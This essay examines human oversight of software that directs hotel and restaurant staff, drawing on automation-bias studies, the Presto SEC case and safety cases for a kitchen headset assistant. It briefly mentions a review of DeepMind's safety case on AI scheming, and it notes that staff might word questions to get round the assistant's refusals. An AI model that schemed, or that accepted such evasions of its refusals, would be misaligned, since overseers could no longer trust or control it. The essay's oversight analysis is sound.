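A person can oversee the system by approving each instruction before it goes out, by watching and intervening, or by setting rules in advance. These methods have different results when that person is away. If a housekeeping supervisor has to approve every ticket, tickets pile up while she is at lunch. If she only watches the screen, tickets go out unchecked, including the wrong ones. If she has set a rule that nobody changes floor more than twice before noon, the rule still applies in her absence.

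Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the approver a "gate" and the watcher a "switch". A small change in the software can turn one into the other. An app might show the supervisor a proposed assignment with the buttons "OK" and "Cancel". If the app waits for her answer, she is a gate, and the design is human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person must act or approve before the system's output takes effect. If the app shows the same screen but sends the attendant after a minute without an answer, she is a switch.

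Baum and Laux do not count approval alone as oversight, because the approver is part of the process that needs checking. This seems too strict for a supervisor who reads every ticket and rejects the bad ones. But they are right that someone who clicks "OK" without reading is not providing oversight, and that someone who watches the system with time and authority can protect people better. Because approval is slow, it makes sense mainly for a few serious decisions, such as Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker.

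Hotel WCM gave every room the same priority points, a rule set in advance that let attendants choose their own order. For Baum and Laux, such a rule controls a running system only if somebody can look at the results and revise the rule. Otherwise it is part of the design. Rules set in advance work at any speed, but they handle only the problems that somebody foresaw.

### The worker who carries out the instruction

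Baum and Laux point out that someone a process needs in order to run is an actor within it, which does not make her its overseer. A hotel attendant who works from a housekeeping app is in the loop in this way, because no room gets cleaned without her. On this view, a hotel can't claim that the app has human oversight just because she has to walk to the room and can see if something is wrong.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge thought it inappropriate for a computer to instruct a person who is only a "transducer", a part that turns a signal into an action, because the computer could use a more reliable part. People who follow instructions also get no practice in thinking for themselves. One housekeeper told Proof News that the device directs you "like if you were a robot".

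The attendant also sees only the instructions that reach her. She cannot notice that the software has booked a delivery for 5 a.m., or that a request for towels never appeared on anyone's list. Her job is to finish rooms, and every objection she raises takes time from that work.

Sometimes the only person in a position to oversee the system is the worker it directs. Baum and Laux suggest two remedies: someone independent can review the overall pattern of instructions, and the software can flag cases where the worker's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. A hotel could let attendants mark an assignment as wrong and have someone outside housekeeping read their reasons each week.

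### The argument that a person will catch errors

The usual case for keeping a person in the loop is that people catch what software gets wrong. It has four premises:

1. Somebody sees the instruction before it does any damage.
2. That person can tell that it is wrong.
3. They have the power to stop or change it.
4. They have reason to do so.

The conclusion follows only if all four conditions are true of the same person, or of people who can talk to each other in time. If a cook knows that an instruction is wrong but can't reach the manager who has the power to cancel it, the restaurant may still serve the dish.

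Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out similar conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. An overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change the system's behavior or its effects), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and her options), self-control (she can choose an action and follow through) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). Epistemic access covers the first two premises, causal power the third and fitting intentions the fourth.

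A person overseeing the system needs self-control as well as information, authority and good intentions, though the usual argument leaves self-control out. It includes being able to keep one's attention on the task. A cook at the end of a double shift might meet the other three conditions and still let a mistake through. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the risk.

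### A lunch rush

A hypothetical restaurant takes 120 orders an hour at lunch. Its software splits each order into three tasks for different kitchen stations, which makes 360 instructions an hour, or one every ten seconds. A delivery customer orders grilled chicken with a salad and types "no sesame, allergy" in the notes. The note appears on the grill screen but not on the salad screen, where the cook sees only "1 house salad". The dressing contains tahini, which is sesame paste, and the order goes out for delivery six minutes later.

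The salad cook sees the instruction within seconds, so somebody sees it in time. The person packing the bag sees the note on the receipt, but has perhaps ten seconds before the driver takes the order. A shift manager could read every instruction, but at five seconds each this would take half of every hour. If one in 1,000 were wrong, she would see, on average, fewer than one error per two-hour lunch. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A kitchen screen is busy at lunch, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly. But errors on it are rare, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites later research in which people got worse over time at monitoring systems that rarely fail.

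Making the manager initial each order would not ensure that the manager pays attention to it. Bainbridge observed that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) raises the same concern about users of AI agents, who may keep reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention.

The second premise fails for the salad cook, who has no reason to think the salad is wrong. The packer knows about the allergy but may not know what is in the dressing. The necessary information is all in the building, but no one person has it. Showing the note at every station would fix this. Other instructions are harder to judge. If the software delays some fries so that they finish with the burger, a cook cannot easily tell whether the delay is good timing or a fault. Bainbridge argued that when a computer considers more factors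 than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. A person can judge only whether the result is acceptable. That would be enough for the salad, because staff can know that sesame must not go in the bag without understanding the queue.

Once they know, the cook and the packer have real power, because the cook can leave off the dressing and the packer can take out the salad. A "report a problem" button would give them much less power if the manager didn't read the messages until three o'clock. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" because they only seem to make a difference. Switching off the whole system is a real option, but then somebody has to direct 360 tasks an hour from paper slips. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process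 was doing. A manager who came out of the office at 12:40 to take over would not know which orders were half finished.

For allergies, the fourth premise is probably the safest of the four, because hardly anyone wants to make a customer ill. It is much weaker when the only person harmed is a colleague who has to walk further. Even with allergies, a packer who sends the salad back makes the order late, and managers may see the alert. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's output quickly. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to file a report after each override might discourage people from overriding.

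Oversight can miss most errors even when each premise usually holds. If each of the four holds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones do, the restaurant catches 0.8^4, or about 41%, of its errors. To catch 90%, each would have to hold about 97% of the time. A second checker with the same odds would raise the share caught to about 65%, but only if the two worked independently, and each may leave the checking to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers.

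So the argument doesn't hold in general, but a restaurant can make it hold for particular errors. If one order in 40 mentions an allergy, the packer has three such orders an hour. A 20-second check with the kitchen on each would take one minute an hour, which even a busy restaurant has time for.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge's main irony is that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate, while taking away the practice that would prepare them. She mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues returned to the problem because society had become highly dependent on complex technology. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to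 AI agents. It cites evidence of fading skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance among people who use AI for long periods, and newcomers may never acquire the skills.

In hotels, planning is the skill most at risk. An attendant who follows an app still makes beds all day, but she no longer works out her route. Dana, the dispatcher at Hotel WCM, knows her attendants well because she assigns their rooms by hand. If the hotel automated her job and kept her on only for emergencies, she would probably know much less about the shift after a year, and her successor might never learn it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly each shift. A hotel could have its dispatcher assign rooms by hand for an hour a day, which would cost little.

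According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Green examined 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask. Such policies can also give a false sense of security. Sterz and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss oversight, since people have caught automated errors in some settings. Their position seems the better one for hotels and restaurants, because many of the errors are obvious to anyone in the room. The usual problem is that this person has little time or authority.

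### Four candidates for the job

A hotel with a housekeeping app could look to at least four people for oversight.

| Candidate | What she can see | How long she has | What she risks by objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant who receives the instruction | The room and the guest, but perhaps only one task at a time | Until she opens the door | A reprimand, a missed quota or, without protection, her job |
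| Dispatcher | The lists, and whatever attendants report by phone | Seconds per assignment | Little, because changing assignments is her job |
| Duty manager with a dashboard | Timers, task updates and overdue requests | Often none, as the instruction has already gone out | Worse figures for her own department |
| Remote operator employed by the vendor | Records from many hotels, but none of the rooms | A second or two per ticket | Trouble with a customer or her employer |

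Attendants see the room most closely but often have the worst means of objecting. Spektor and colleagues describe Violet, an attendant at Hotel WCM whose phone battery runs out while she scrolls for the right item in the app. She then can't report "do not disturb" rooms, so she writes them on paper. Louisa, another attendant, finds it frustrating to type reports when she works with her hands. Phoning would be easier for attendants, but when one called about a repair, Dana told her to enter it in the app. These obstacles remain even though objecting is fairly safe at the hotel, where a union contract protects the attendants and the researchers had heard of no case of managers using the app to discipline anyone.

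Dana comes closest to meeting all four conditions. While the researchers watched, an attendant phoned to say that a newly assigned room had a "do not disturb" sign. The attendant ran to check the replacements Dana offered, and three of those had signs too. This was tiring for the attendant, but Dana learned of each bad assignment almost at once and could change it without asking anyone. But Dana knows about the rooms only from such calls, and she took six of them during the visit. She also makes many of the assignments herself, so somebody else needs to check those.

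A dashboard shows a manager whether staff have followed their instructions, but not whether the instructions were right. A room could be overdue because the attendant is slow or because the guest is still in bed. Ruby, a housekeeping manager at the hotel, pastes the same message several times when attendants don't reply. They often say they didn't hear the notification, and she doesn't believe them. But an attendant whose phone has died, as Violet's did, couldn't reply either. To find out, the manager would have to call or visit instead of relying on the dashboard.

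The app's records are more useful for reviewing work after it is done. When a guest reported a missing suitcase, Lee, a front office manager, used the app to find out who had handled the bags. The worker said he had left nothing behind, and the guest then found the suitcase in the boot of the car. A manager could also use the records to find out which instructions keep going wrong, which would help later attendants, though not those already affected.

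There seems to be no public account of a vendor's remote operator overseeing a hotel's housekeeping, so the fourth case rests on general reasoning. If one operator covered 200 hotels with 100 tickets a day each, she would have about 1.4 seconds per ticket in an eight-hour shift. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when signs of trouble arrive late or are scattered across several systems. The operator would also have a conflict of interest, because reporting a fault would mean telling a customer that her employer's product is defective.

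But she could notice patterns that are invisible in any one hotel. If the share of wrong tickets rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, a single hotel might put it down to chance, but the monthly total across 200 hotels would rise from 600 to 1,200. That would be hard to miss, provided that staff mark wrong tickets as wrong. In the nearest real case, Andon's staff eventually intervened about the worker who kept arriving late at the San Francisco shop.

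### What hotel managers expect their job to become

How well a duty manager can oversee an app depends partly on how software changes the rest of her job. *Integrating algorithmic management in hotels* (Jianu, Ashton and Lugosi, 2025) surveyed 22 experts in the UK, 13 hotel managers and nine academics, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's combined answers. The first round produced 159 statements, which the researchers condensed into 31. Fifteen experts rated these in the second round. Thirteen, only six of them hotel managers, then reconsidered the six statements that had fallen short of 60% agreement. The experts were predicting what would happen, so the study does not record how managers behave.

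In the second round, 80% of respondents agreed that algorithmic management would make managers more efficient, and 80% agreed that workers and managers would lose autonomy and control. Two-thirds saw a risk that managers would lose touch with the informal feelings of their teams. Some raised the idea of managers working from an "algorithmic cockpit", removed from the lives of operational staff. Whether this happens may depend on the design of the system and the culture of the hotel.

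Jianu and colleagues conclude that line managers will do more of what they call "algorithmic coaching", which means explaining the software's decisions to staff and helping them cope with its effects. In a university press release, *Are hotel managers becoming obsolete in the age of AI?* (Gould, 2025), Jianu says, "Managers must evolve from controllers to coaches." Some of the experts thought the software would free up time for this, but the researchers warn that it may instead create new administrative work, because somebody has to enter data and interpret the results.

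Coaching could make managers better overseers. A manager who spends an extra hour in the corridors sees the rooms and hears complaints that no dashboard shows. In one of the paper's examples, scheduling software assigns shifts that staff find unreasonably long. The manager explains the reasoning, agrees on a compromise with them and visibly changes the schedule.

But the paper also expects managers to justify the software's decisions to staff, and it is hard to question a system while persuading others to accept it. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where the same person has to pick the best candidates and check the software for unfairness. Hotels may also judge managers by figures from the software that directs their staff, so a manager who shortens an attendant's list to spare her back could look inefficient.

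In the final round, eight of the 13 experts agreed that managers would have "more control but less empowerment for setting boundaries". Setting boundaries means making rules in advance, which is the only kind of oversight that works when nobody is watching. If the eight are right, a duty manager will be able to track every attendant by the minute and move room 301 to someone else's list, but head office or the vendor will decide that the list has 14 rooms. A forecast by eight people is weak evidence, but a hotel could easily check it by asking its duty managers which of the app's settings they are allowed to change and when they last changed one.

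## What studies of human-in-the-loop designs have found

The closest study of people overseeing a staff-directing system seems to be Spektor and colleagues' study of Hotel WCM, a unionised hotel on the US West Coast. Its housekeeping department generates more than 3,000 service and maintenance tickets a month. The dispatcher and supervisors assign the day's new tasks by hand, so the design is human-in-the-loop for those tasks. The researchers interviewed 60 people over three days, including 37 room attendants, seven housemen (who fetch linen and deliver things to guests), six housekeeping managers and Dana, the dispatcher.

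The hotel has a list of which attendant covers which section, but Dana said it confuses her and she doesn't use it. Spektor and colleagues doubt that she could remember everything she needs in a larger hotel, or in one where the front desk could also mark rooms as urgent. They suggest giving her a second monitor and retiring programs that duplicate newer ones. The changes are modest, but an overseer who has to search through tabs while the phone rings has less time to think about the assignment.

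Attendants can also correct the app's order of rooms, except for VIP rooms, which supervisors still make them clean as assigned.

Some corrections never reach the app's records. When a guest has trashed a room, the attendant asks for help through the app, and a manager or houseman quickly comes to clear the rubbish. One manager said that instead of changing the attendant's credits in the app, he and his colleagues keep a mental note of the extra work and sort it out later with the paperwork. Until then, the app counts the room as ordinary work. If the hotel switched to automatic dispatch, software that relied on those records would underestimate how hard some rooms are.

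The hotel's 15-minute escalation rule catches requests that nobody has answered. Zhen, a guest services agent, also watches for these and phones the department after 10 or 15 minutes. But the rule can't catch a wrong request that somebody accepts promptly. It can also raise an alarm about an attendant who has done nothing wrong, such as Violet, whose phone dies during the shift. Her own charger doesn't fit, and charging the phone over lunch cuts into her break and fills the battery only about halfway. A few spare chargers could prevent some of these alarms.

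People also introduce errors. One attendant who doesn't read English well has memorised that the third box on her screen is for the lamp and the fourth for the television. If an update moved the boxes, she might report the wrong fault. Another said she sometimes enters the wrong order, and colleagues arrive to fix things before she can correct it. At least 12 attendants and housemen preferred to make requests by phone, by radio or in person. Yuki finds it slow to request a pillow in the app, so she looks for one in the closet herself.

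The study covers one hotel, one dispatcher and three days. The researchers interviewed attendants in English, in groups, for about ten minutes at a time, so the more fluent speakers said more. The hotel had also configured the app with unusual care and was willing to let researchers in. Most importantly, nobody counted how many assignments were wrong or how many of those Dana caught. The study explains how a person can improve on the app's assignments, but it doesn't show whether manual dispatch makes fewer mistakes than automatic dispatch.

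### Presto's remote order takers

Presto Voice, which takes orders from drive-through customers, relied on people whom neither customers nor investors could see. It does not direct staff, but a mistake in an order can put a wrong instruction on a kitchen screen. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what the product's maker, Presto, had told investors.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the product worked. The first version to use Presto's own technology reached restaurants in September 2022. Software turned each customer's speech into text, and workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, read the text and entered every order. The software then read a confirmation to the customer. In a more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

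Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order taking and had "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Those rates counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. In December 2023, Presto disclosed that the average rate for its own technology was 85%. At that rate, staff at a restaurant using the first version would have stepped in on 15 of every 100 orders, while remote workers entered all 100. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

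The remote workers also made it hard to judge the software. In January 2022 one executive wrote to another that with humans in the loop, "accuracy is not a major concern". If people enter every order, a high accuracy figure may reflect their work more than the quality of the speech recognition. A hotel that buys a dispatch app advertised as 95% automatic should therefore ask whether that figure counts work done by the vendor's own staff. If the vendor later removed those workers to save money, the app could get worse even though the hotel had changed nothing.

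The SEC was concerned with what Presto told investors, so its order does not give the number of mistakes that remote workers made or caught. Some transcription errors would have been hard to catch from text alone. If the software transcribed "no cheese" as "more cheese", a worker who could not hear the customer would have little reason to doubt it.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

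Laboratory experiments supply some of the numbers missing from these two cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together. It reports the pooled results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. A *g* of 0.5 means an improvement of half a standard deviation.

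| How people with AI did | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, when choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, when creating something open-ended | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. The AI improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but a hotel-review site that wanted the fewest mistakes would have done better to use the AI alone.

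The same researchers also had people classify bird pictures with an AI that was again 73% accurate. People got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. If the errors of people and AI were independent, someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews. Participants came close to this limit on the birds but fell far short on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

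If so, an attendant at the door should improve on a housekeeping app's judgement of whether a guest has left, because she can knock. A duty manager who rearranges the app's schedule for 400 rooms from an office could easily make it worse. On average, explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence level made no clear difference, so showing the reasons for the app's ranking may not help the manager much in correcting it.

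Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hotel. AI has also improved a great deal since June 2023, so it probably now does better than people alone on more of these tasks. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, with the person choosing last. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and they found a small gain from combining people and AI, which could be chance. A hotel could divide the work this way by having software calculate the workloads and attendants say whether a room is ready.

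### Suggestions to customer-service agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer service, which has some things in common with front-desk work. The 5,172 agents in the study answered small businesses' questions by chat for a software company. A language model suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. With these suggestions, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less skilled agents resolved about 30% more, while the most skilled became slightly faster but gave slightly worse service.

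The assistant made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation, so agents did not have to detect every gap in its knowledge. Agents also kept some of their improvement when the software went down, particularly those who had followed its suggestions closely, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues take as evidence that they had learned from it. Bainbridge's worry about fading skills therefore does not apply to every tool, at least over a few months. A new clerk can learn from an assistant that shows her a good answer, but she learns little about planning from an app that shows only the next room number.

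The study did not count how many wrong suggestions agents caught. An agent who resolves more issues an hour may still let some bad advice through. Managers also decided when each agent got the assistant, so the main results come from comparing how agents' work changed after they got it with how it changed over the same period for agents who did not yet have it.

A later study, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed 5,940 Alibaba customer service agents with less than a year in the job. About half, chosen at random, could see an AI's diagnosis of the customer's problem and its proposed solution. Those with access used the suggestions in about a fifth of chats. Access cut the time to identify the problem by 7.9% and slightly raised customers' ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days equally often with or without it. The assistant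 gave agents no new powers, and company rules still limited what they could offer. Similarly, an assistant might help a hotel clerk apologise well to a guest with a dirty room without making her any more able to get it cleaned.

Access to the assistant raised ratings for the lowest-rated fifth of agents by 0.81 points on a five-point scale but lowered them for the highest-rated fifth by 0.28. Customers of the top group also came back slightly more often. Agents typically handled two or three chats at once, and the top group seem to have spent more time in their other chats when they used the assistant, which left customers waiting. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive because some of the estimates are imprecise. A hotel that gives someone like Dana a faster tool could have a similar problem, because a good dispatcher may use it to take on more calls at once and give each one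 less attention.

### Catching errors under pressure

To count the errors people catch, researchers need to know which of the AI's answers are wrong. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) knew this in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first, then two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's.

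*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier paper on the experiment, counts 38 of these harmful changes and 29 cases in which the AI led an expert to correct a mistake. Yet the experts' estimates were, on average, closer to the truth with the AI. This can happen if the AI moves many bad estimates closer to the truth without making them accurate enough to count as correct.

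The time limit made harmful changes worse but not more common. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer completely), experts' reliance in these cases rose from 0.58 to 0.65. A companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found that under a time limit, how far experts followed the AI was also less closely tied to how close its estimate was to their own. People in a hurry may thus pay less attention when the software's answer is far from what they expected, which is a useful warning sign.

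More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. A new barista who asks an AI about an ingredient through a headset might therefore accept more wrong answers than the pathologists did, though she can check the label on the bottle.

In *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider simulated conditions closer to those at a busy counter. Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers waiting in a queue and earned bonuses for serving them quickly. They were more willing to take the algorithm's advice when it was good and when customers arrived quickly. When both were true, they increasingly accepted the advice by default as the experiment went on. This was sensible, because the good algorithm improved their recommendations. In a restaurant, the same habit would save time on hundreds of ordinary orders but could lead staff to miss a dish containing sesame for a customer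 who is allergic to it.

Alibaba's agents, by contrast, used AI suggestions less when they had more chats open. The difference may lie in what happens if a worker does nothing. An agent has to read a suggestion and click to send it, so ignoring it can be quicker, whereas a housekeeping ticket that goes out automatically takes effect unless somebody stops it. Pressure could therefore make workers rely less on optional suggestions and more on automatic instructions.

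Raising the stakes does not reliably improve people's decisions. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure lowered accuracy and led people to rely on AI advice less appropriately. When participants stood to lose money, they spent 40% longer on their first decision, but their overall accuracy still fell. A manager who threatens to dock pay for missed errors might slow down checking without improving it.

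The effort of making a correction also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more of the wrong figures. Attendants at Hotel WCM face a similar burden when they have to scroll through menus and type in English to report a problem. They would probably report more problems if they could press a single button marked "wrong", with an optional phone call to explain.

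In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses had no consistent effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that bonuses did not raise the overall accuracy of human raters working with an AI's help. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse on cases where the AI was wrong, but there was no sign of this when they saw only its search results and evidence.

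If a housekeeping app shows "guest checked out by phone at 10:42" instead of just "ready to clean," the attendant has a reason to knock before going in, because the guest may still be in the room.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between these studies comes from whether the person knows something the software does not. The pathologists looked at the same images as the AI, so to catch a mistake they had to interpret the image better. When an attendant tells Dana that a room has a "do not disturb" sign, she needs no special skill to see that the assignment is wrong. Hotels and restaurants have many errors of this simpler kind, which is a reason to expect better results there than in the laboratory, provided the information reaches someone who can act on it.

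Feedback can improve a person's judgement. Dana often learns within a minute that a replacement room was no better, and a chat agent can tell from the customer's next message whether a suggestion made sense. But the packer in a takeaway kitchen may never hear what happened to a customer with an allergy, so she could keep making the same mistake. A restaurant could help by telling staff each week which of their changes were right.

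The type of task also matters. People and AI tend to combine well on open-ended work, such as drafting a reply to a guest. On decisions between set options, such as choosing which room comes next, the average combination did worse than the better of the two alone. People overseeing an AI may also misunderstand their job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to oversee an AI that graded tests mostly began by grading the tests themselves. They later proposed concentrating on unusual answers and extreme marks, where they expected the AI to do worse.

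Workload can cancel any of these advantages. A dispatcher who knows that a lift is broken will still send someone to the wrong floor if she has no time to look at the ticket. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that over 70% of experiments on AI and work used simple, well-defined tasks. They reported productivity gains of about 20–60% in controlled trials but 15–30% in field experiments, so hotels should probably expect the smaller gains.

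### Thirty wrong tickets a month

The earlier example of a hotel with 30 wrong tickets out of 3,000 a month can also show the effect of an overseer's workload. Suppose an overseer checks every ticket and catches 80% of the wrong ones on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones. Suppose she also mistakenly changes 0.5% of the correct tickets on both kinds of shift, or about 15 of the 2,970 a month. Beck and colleagues call a missed error an undercorrection and a needless change an overcorrection.

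| Who checks what | Wrong tickets caught | Correct tickets spoiled | Wrong tickets that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Every ticket, if all shifts are quiet | 24 | 15 | 21 |
| Every ticket, if all shifts are busy | 12 | 15 | 33 |

On busy shifts, the hotel has more wrong tickets with the overseer than without her. In general, checking reduces the number of wrong tickets only if *c* × *p* is greater than *f* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of tickets that are wrong, *c* is the share of those she catches and *f* is the share of correct tickets she spoils. With 1% of tickets wrong and a catch rate of 40%, she has to spoil fewer than about one correct ticket in 250, and this limit becomes harder to meet as the app becomes more reliable.

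A real hotel has both quiet and busy shifts, and errors may be more common on busy ones, when the front desk is more likely to forget an update. Suppose that busy shifts produce half of all tickets but 20 of the 30 wrong ones. The overseer catches 8 of the 10 errors on quiet shifts and 8 of the 20 on busy ones, or 16 in all. She misses the other 14 and makes 15 correct tickets wrong, which leaves 29 wrong tickets, one fewer than if nobody had checked.

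These errors may not be equally bad. If a missed error wastes ten minutes and a needless change wastes three, the overseer saves just under two hours of staff time a month, far less than the 25 hours she spends checking.

She could leave fewer tickets wrong by checking only the risky ones. Suppose the hotel can pick out 300 risky tickets, such as urgent rooms and phone checkouts, which include 20 of the 30 errors. With so few to read, she might catch 80% of those errors, or 16, even on busy days, and introduce errors into only one or two correct tickets. About 15 wrong tickets would remain, fewer than if she checked all 3,000 on quiet shifts. The checking would take two and a half hours and save about the same amount of staff time.

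## Assurance: the evidence needed before and during use

An overseer who reads only the 300 riskiest tickets leaves the other 2,700 to the software, so the hotel needs another reason to trust how those are handled. Assurance is evidence and argument, which others can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The field's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines it more briefly as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Assurance about a housekeeping app can only be about something specific the app should do, such as never sending one attendant to a room that needs two.

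Testing, certification, audits and legal compliance can all add to assurance, but a restaurant could have any of them and still not know whether its headset assistant is safe.

| Activity | What it establishes | What the restaurant may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How the assistant answered a set of questions | Whether staff ask questions like those |
| Certification | That an outside body found a product, or a company's way of working, in line with a standard | Whether the standard covers wrong answers about recipes |
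| Audit | Whether people followed the rules | Whether the rules were any good |
| Legal compliance | Whether the company meets its legal duties | Whether something lawful could still make a guest ill |

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Its claim that "without standards we have advice, not assurance" seems too strict. A café owner who checks every recipe against the labels on the bottles and shows an inspector the results has good grounds for trusting her allergen list, even if she has never read a standard. A standard mainly helps strangers compare her evidence with someone else's. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* says that AI developers can also assure their own products, so a buyer should ask who outside the company has seen the evidence.

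### A safety case for a headset assistant

A safety case is a document that makes a claim about a system's safety in a stated use and sets out the argument and evidence for it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the link between the evidence and the claim. The argument is easy to leave out. For example, a vendor may report 3,000 correct answers in a test, but these support a claim about safety during Saturday lunch only if somebody explains why the test conditions resembled that service.

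The claim should also have limits. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a claim as applying only for a certain time and under stated conditions.

Suppose a burger chain wants to try a headset assistant in 20 kitchens. It starts with jobs that Burger King's Patty already does, which include reciting recipes, confirming the steps for limited-time offers and guiding staff through cleaning, according to The Jerusalem Post. The chain's claim might read:

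> In these 20 restaurants, from 1 February to 30 April, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's answers about making listed items or cleaning listed machines will be dangerous to follow.

Three smaller claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Lapses when |
|---|---|---|
| Answers match the chain's current manuals | 3,000 varied questions, asked through real headsets in working kitchens, with no dangerous answer | The vendor changes the model, or the chain changes a manual or machine |
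| Staff would notice many of the dangerous answers that remain | Trainers plant errors in a practice kitchen and watch what new and experienced staff do | Most of the crew have never worked without the headset |
| The assistant declines questions about allergens, electrical repairs and anything else off its list | 3,000 such questions, many of them indirect | The vendor changes the model, or staff find a wording that gets round the refusal |

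The agreement between the assistant's answers and the manuals has to justify the figure of 1 in 1,000 by itself. Staff vigilance adds only a little protection, because a cook in her first week might not question an instruction to skip the final rinse, though an experienced one would. The refusals matter because the tests don't cover questions that the chain never meant the assistant to answer.

A safety case should also list the reasons it might be wrong, which specialists call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for recording what each doubt is, why it matters, who reviews it, when and where it could arise, and how the company will watch for it. The burger chain might use one card to record that its kitchens may be louder at weekend lunches than during the tests, so an area manager will listen to 50 Saturday recordings a month.

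*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for AI agents at a company it calls RobotCorp, and leaves some doubts, or defeaters, open. One is that continued use of the agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. According to the paper, more evidence or better arguments could not resolve this doubt. In a kitchen, for example, cooks might gradually stop reading the manuals. Tests before launch cannot detect a habit that takes six months to form, which is a good reason to give the safety claim an end date.

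People outside the organisation should also review the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was not capable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found an incomplete main claim, inadequate definitions and unresolved defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. A restaurant chain's first safety case will probably have flaws at least as serious.

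### Adding allergen questions

If the chain lets the assistant tell staff whether a milkshake contains nuts, most of this safety case has to change. A wrong answer could kill someone, so the chain might lower its limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It can no longer rely on staff to notice errors, because they can't see hazelnut in a chocolate sauce. The case also needs a new supporting claim that the recipe record matches the bottles on the counter that day. That claim no longer holds when a supplier sends a substitute, so a case that used to last three months might now last only until the next delivery.

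The chain could object that 1 in 10,000 is too strict because staff without headsets also make mistakes. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces, and that this argument is weaker when the old method was never certified either. The chain would first have to measure how often its own staff make mistakes. If testers posing as guests found that staff missed an allergen once in 200 answers, an assistant that missed one in 5,000 would be a great improvement, and waiting for 1 in 10,000 would leave guests worse off. Researchers at the University of Calgary collected 107 examples of restaurant staff handling an allergic customer's order successfully and 61 of staff failing, but these were cases that people chose to report, so they don't give a failure rate.

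The chain's main options are an assistant that refuses allergen questions, one that reads out an approved record and one that composes its own answers.

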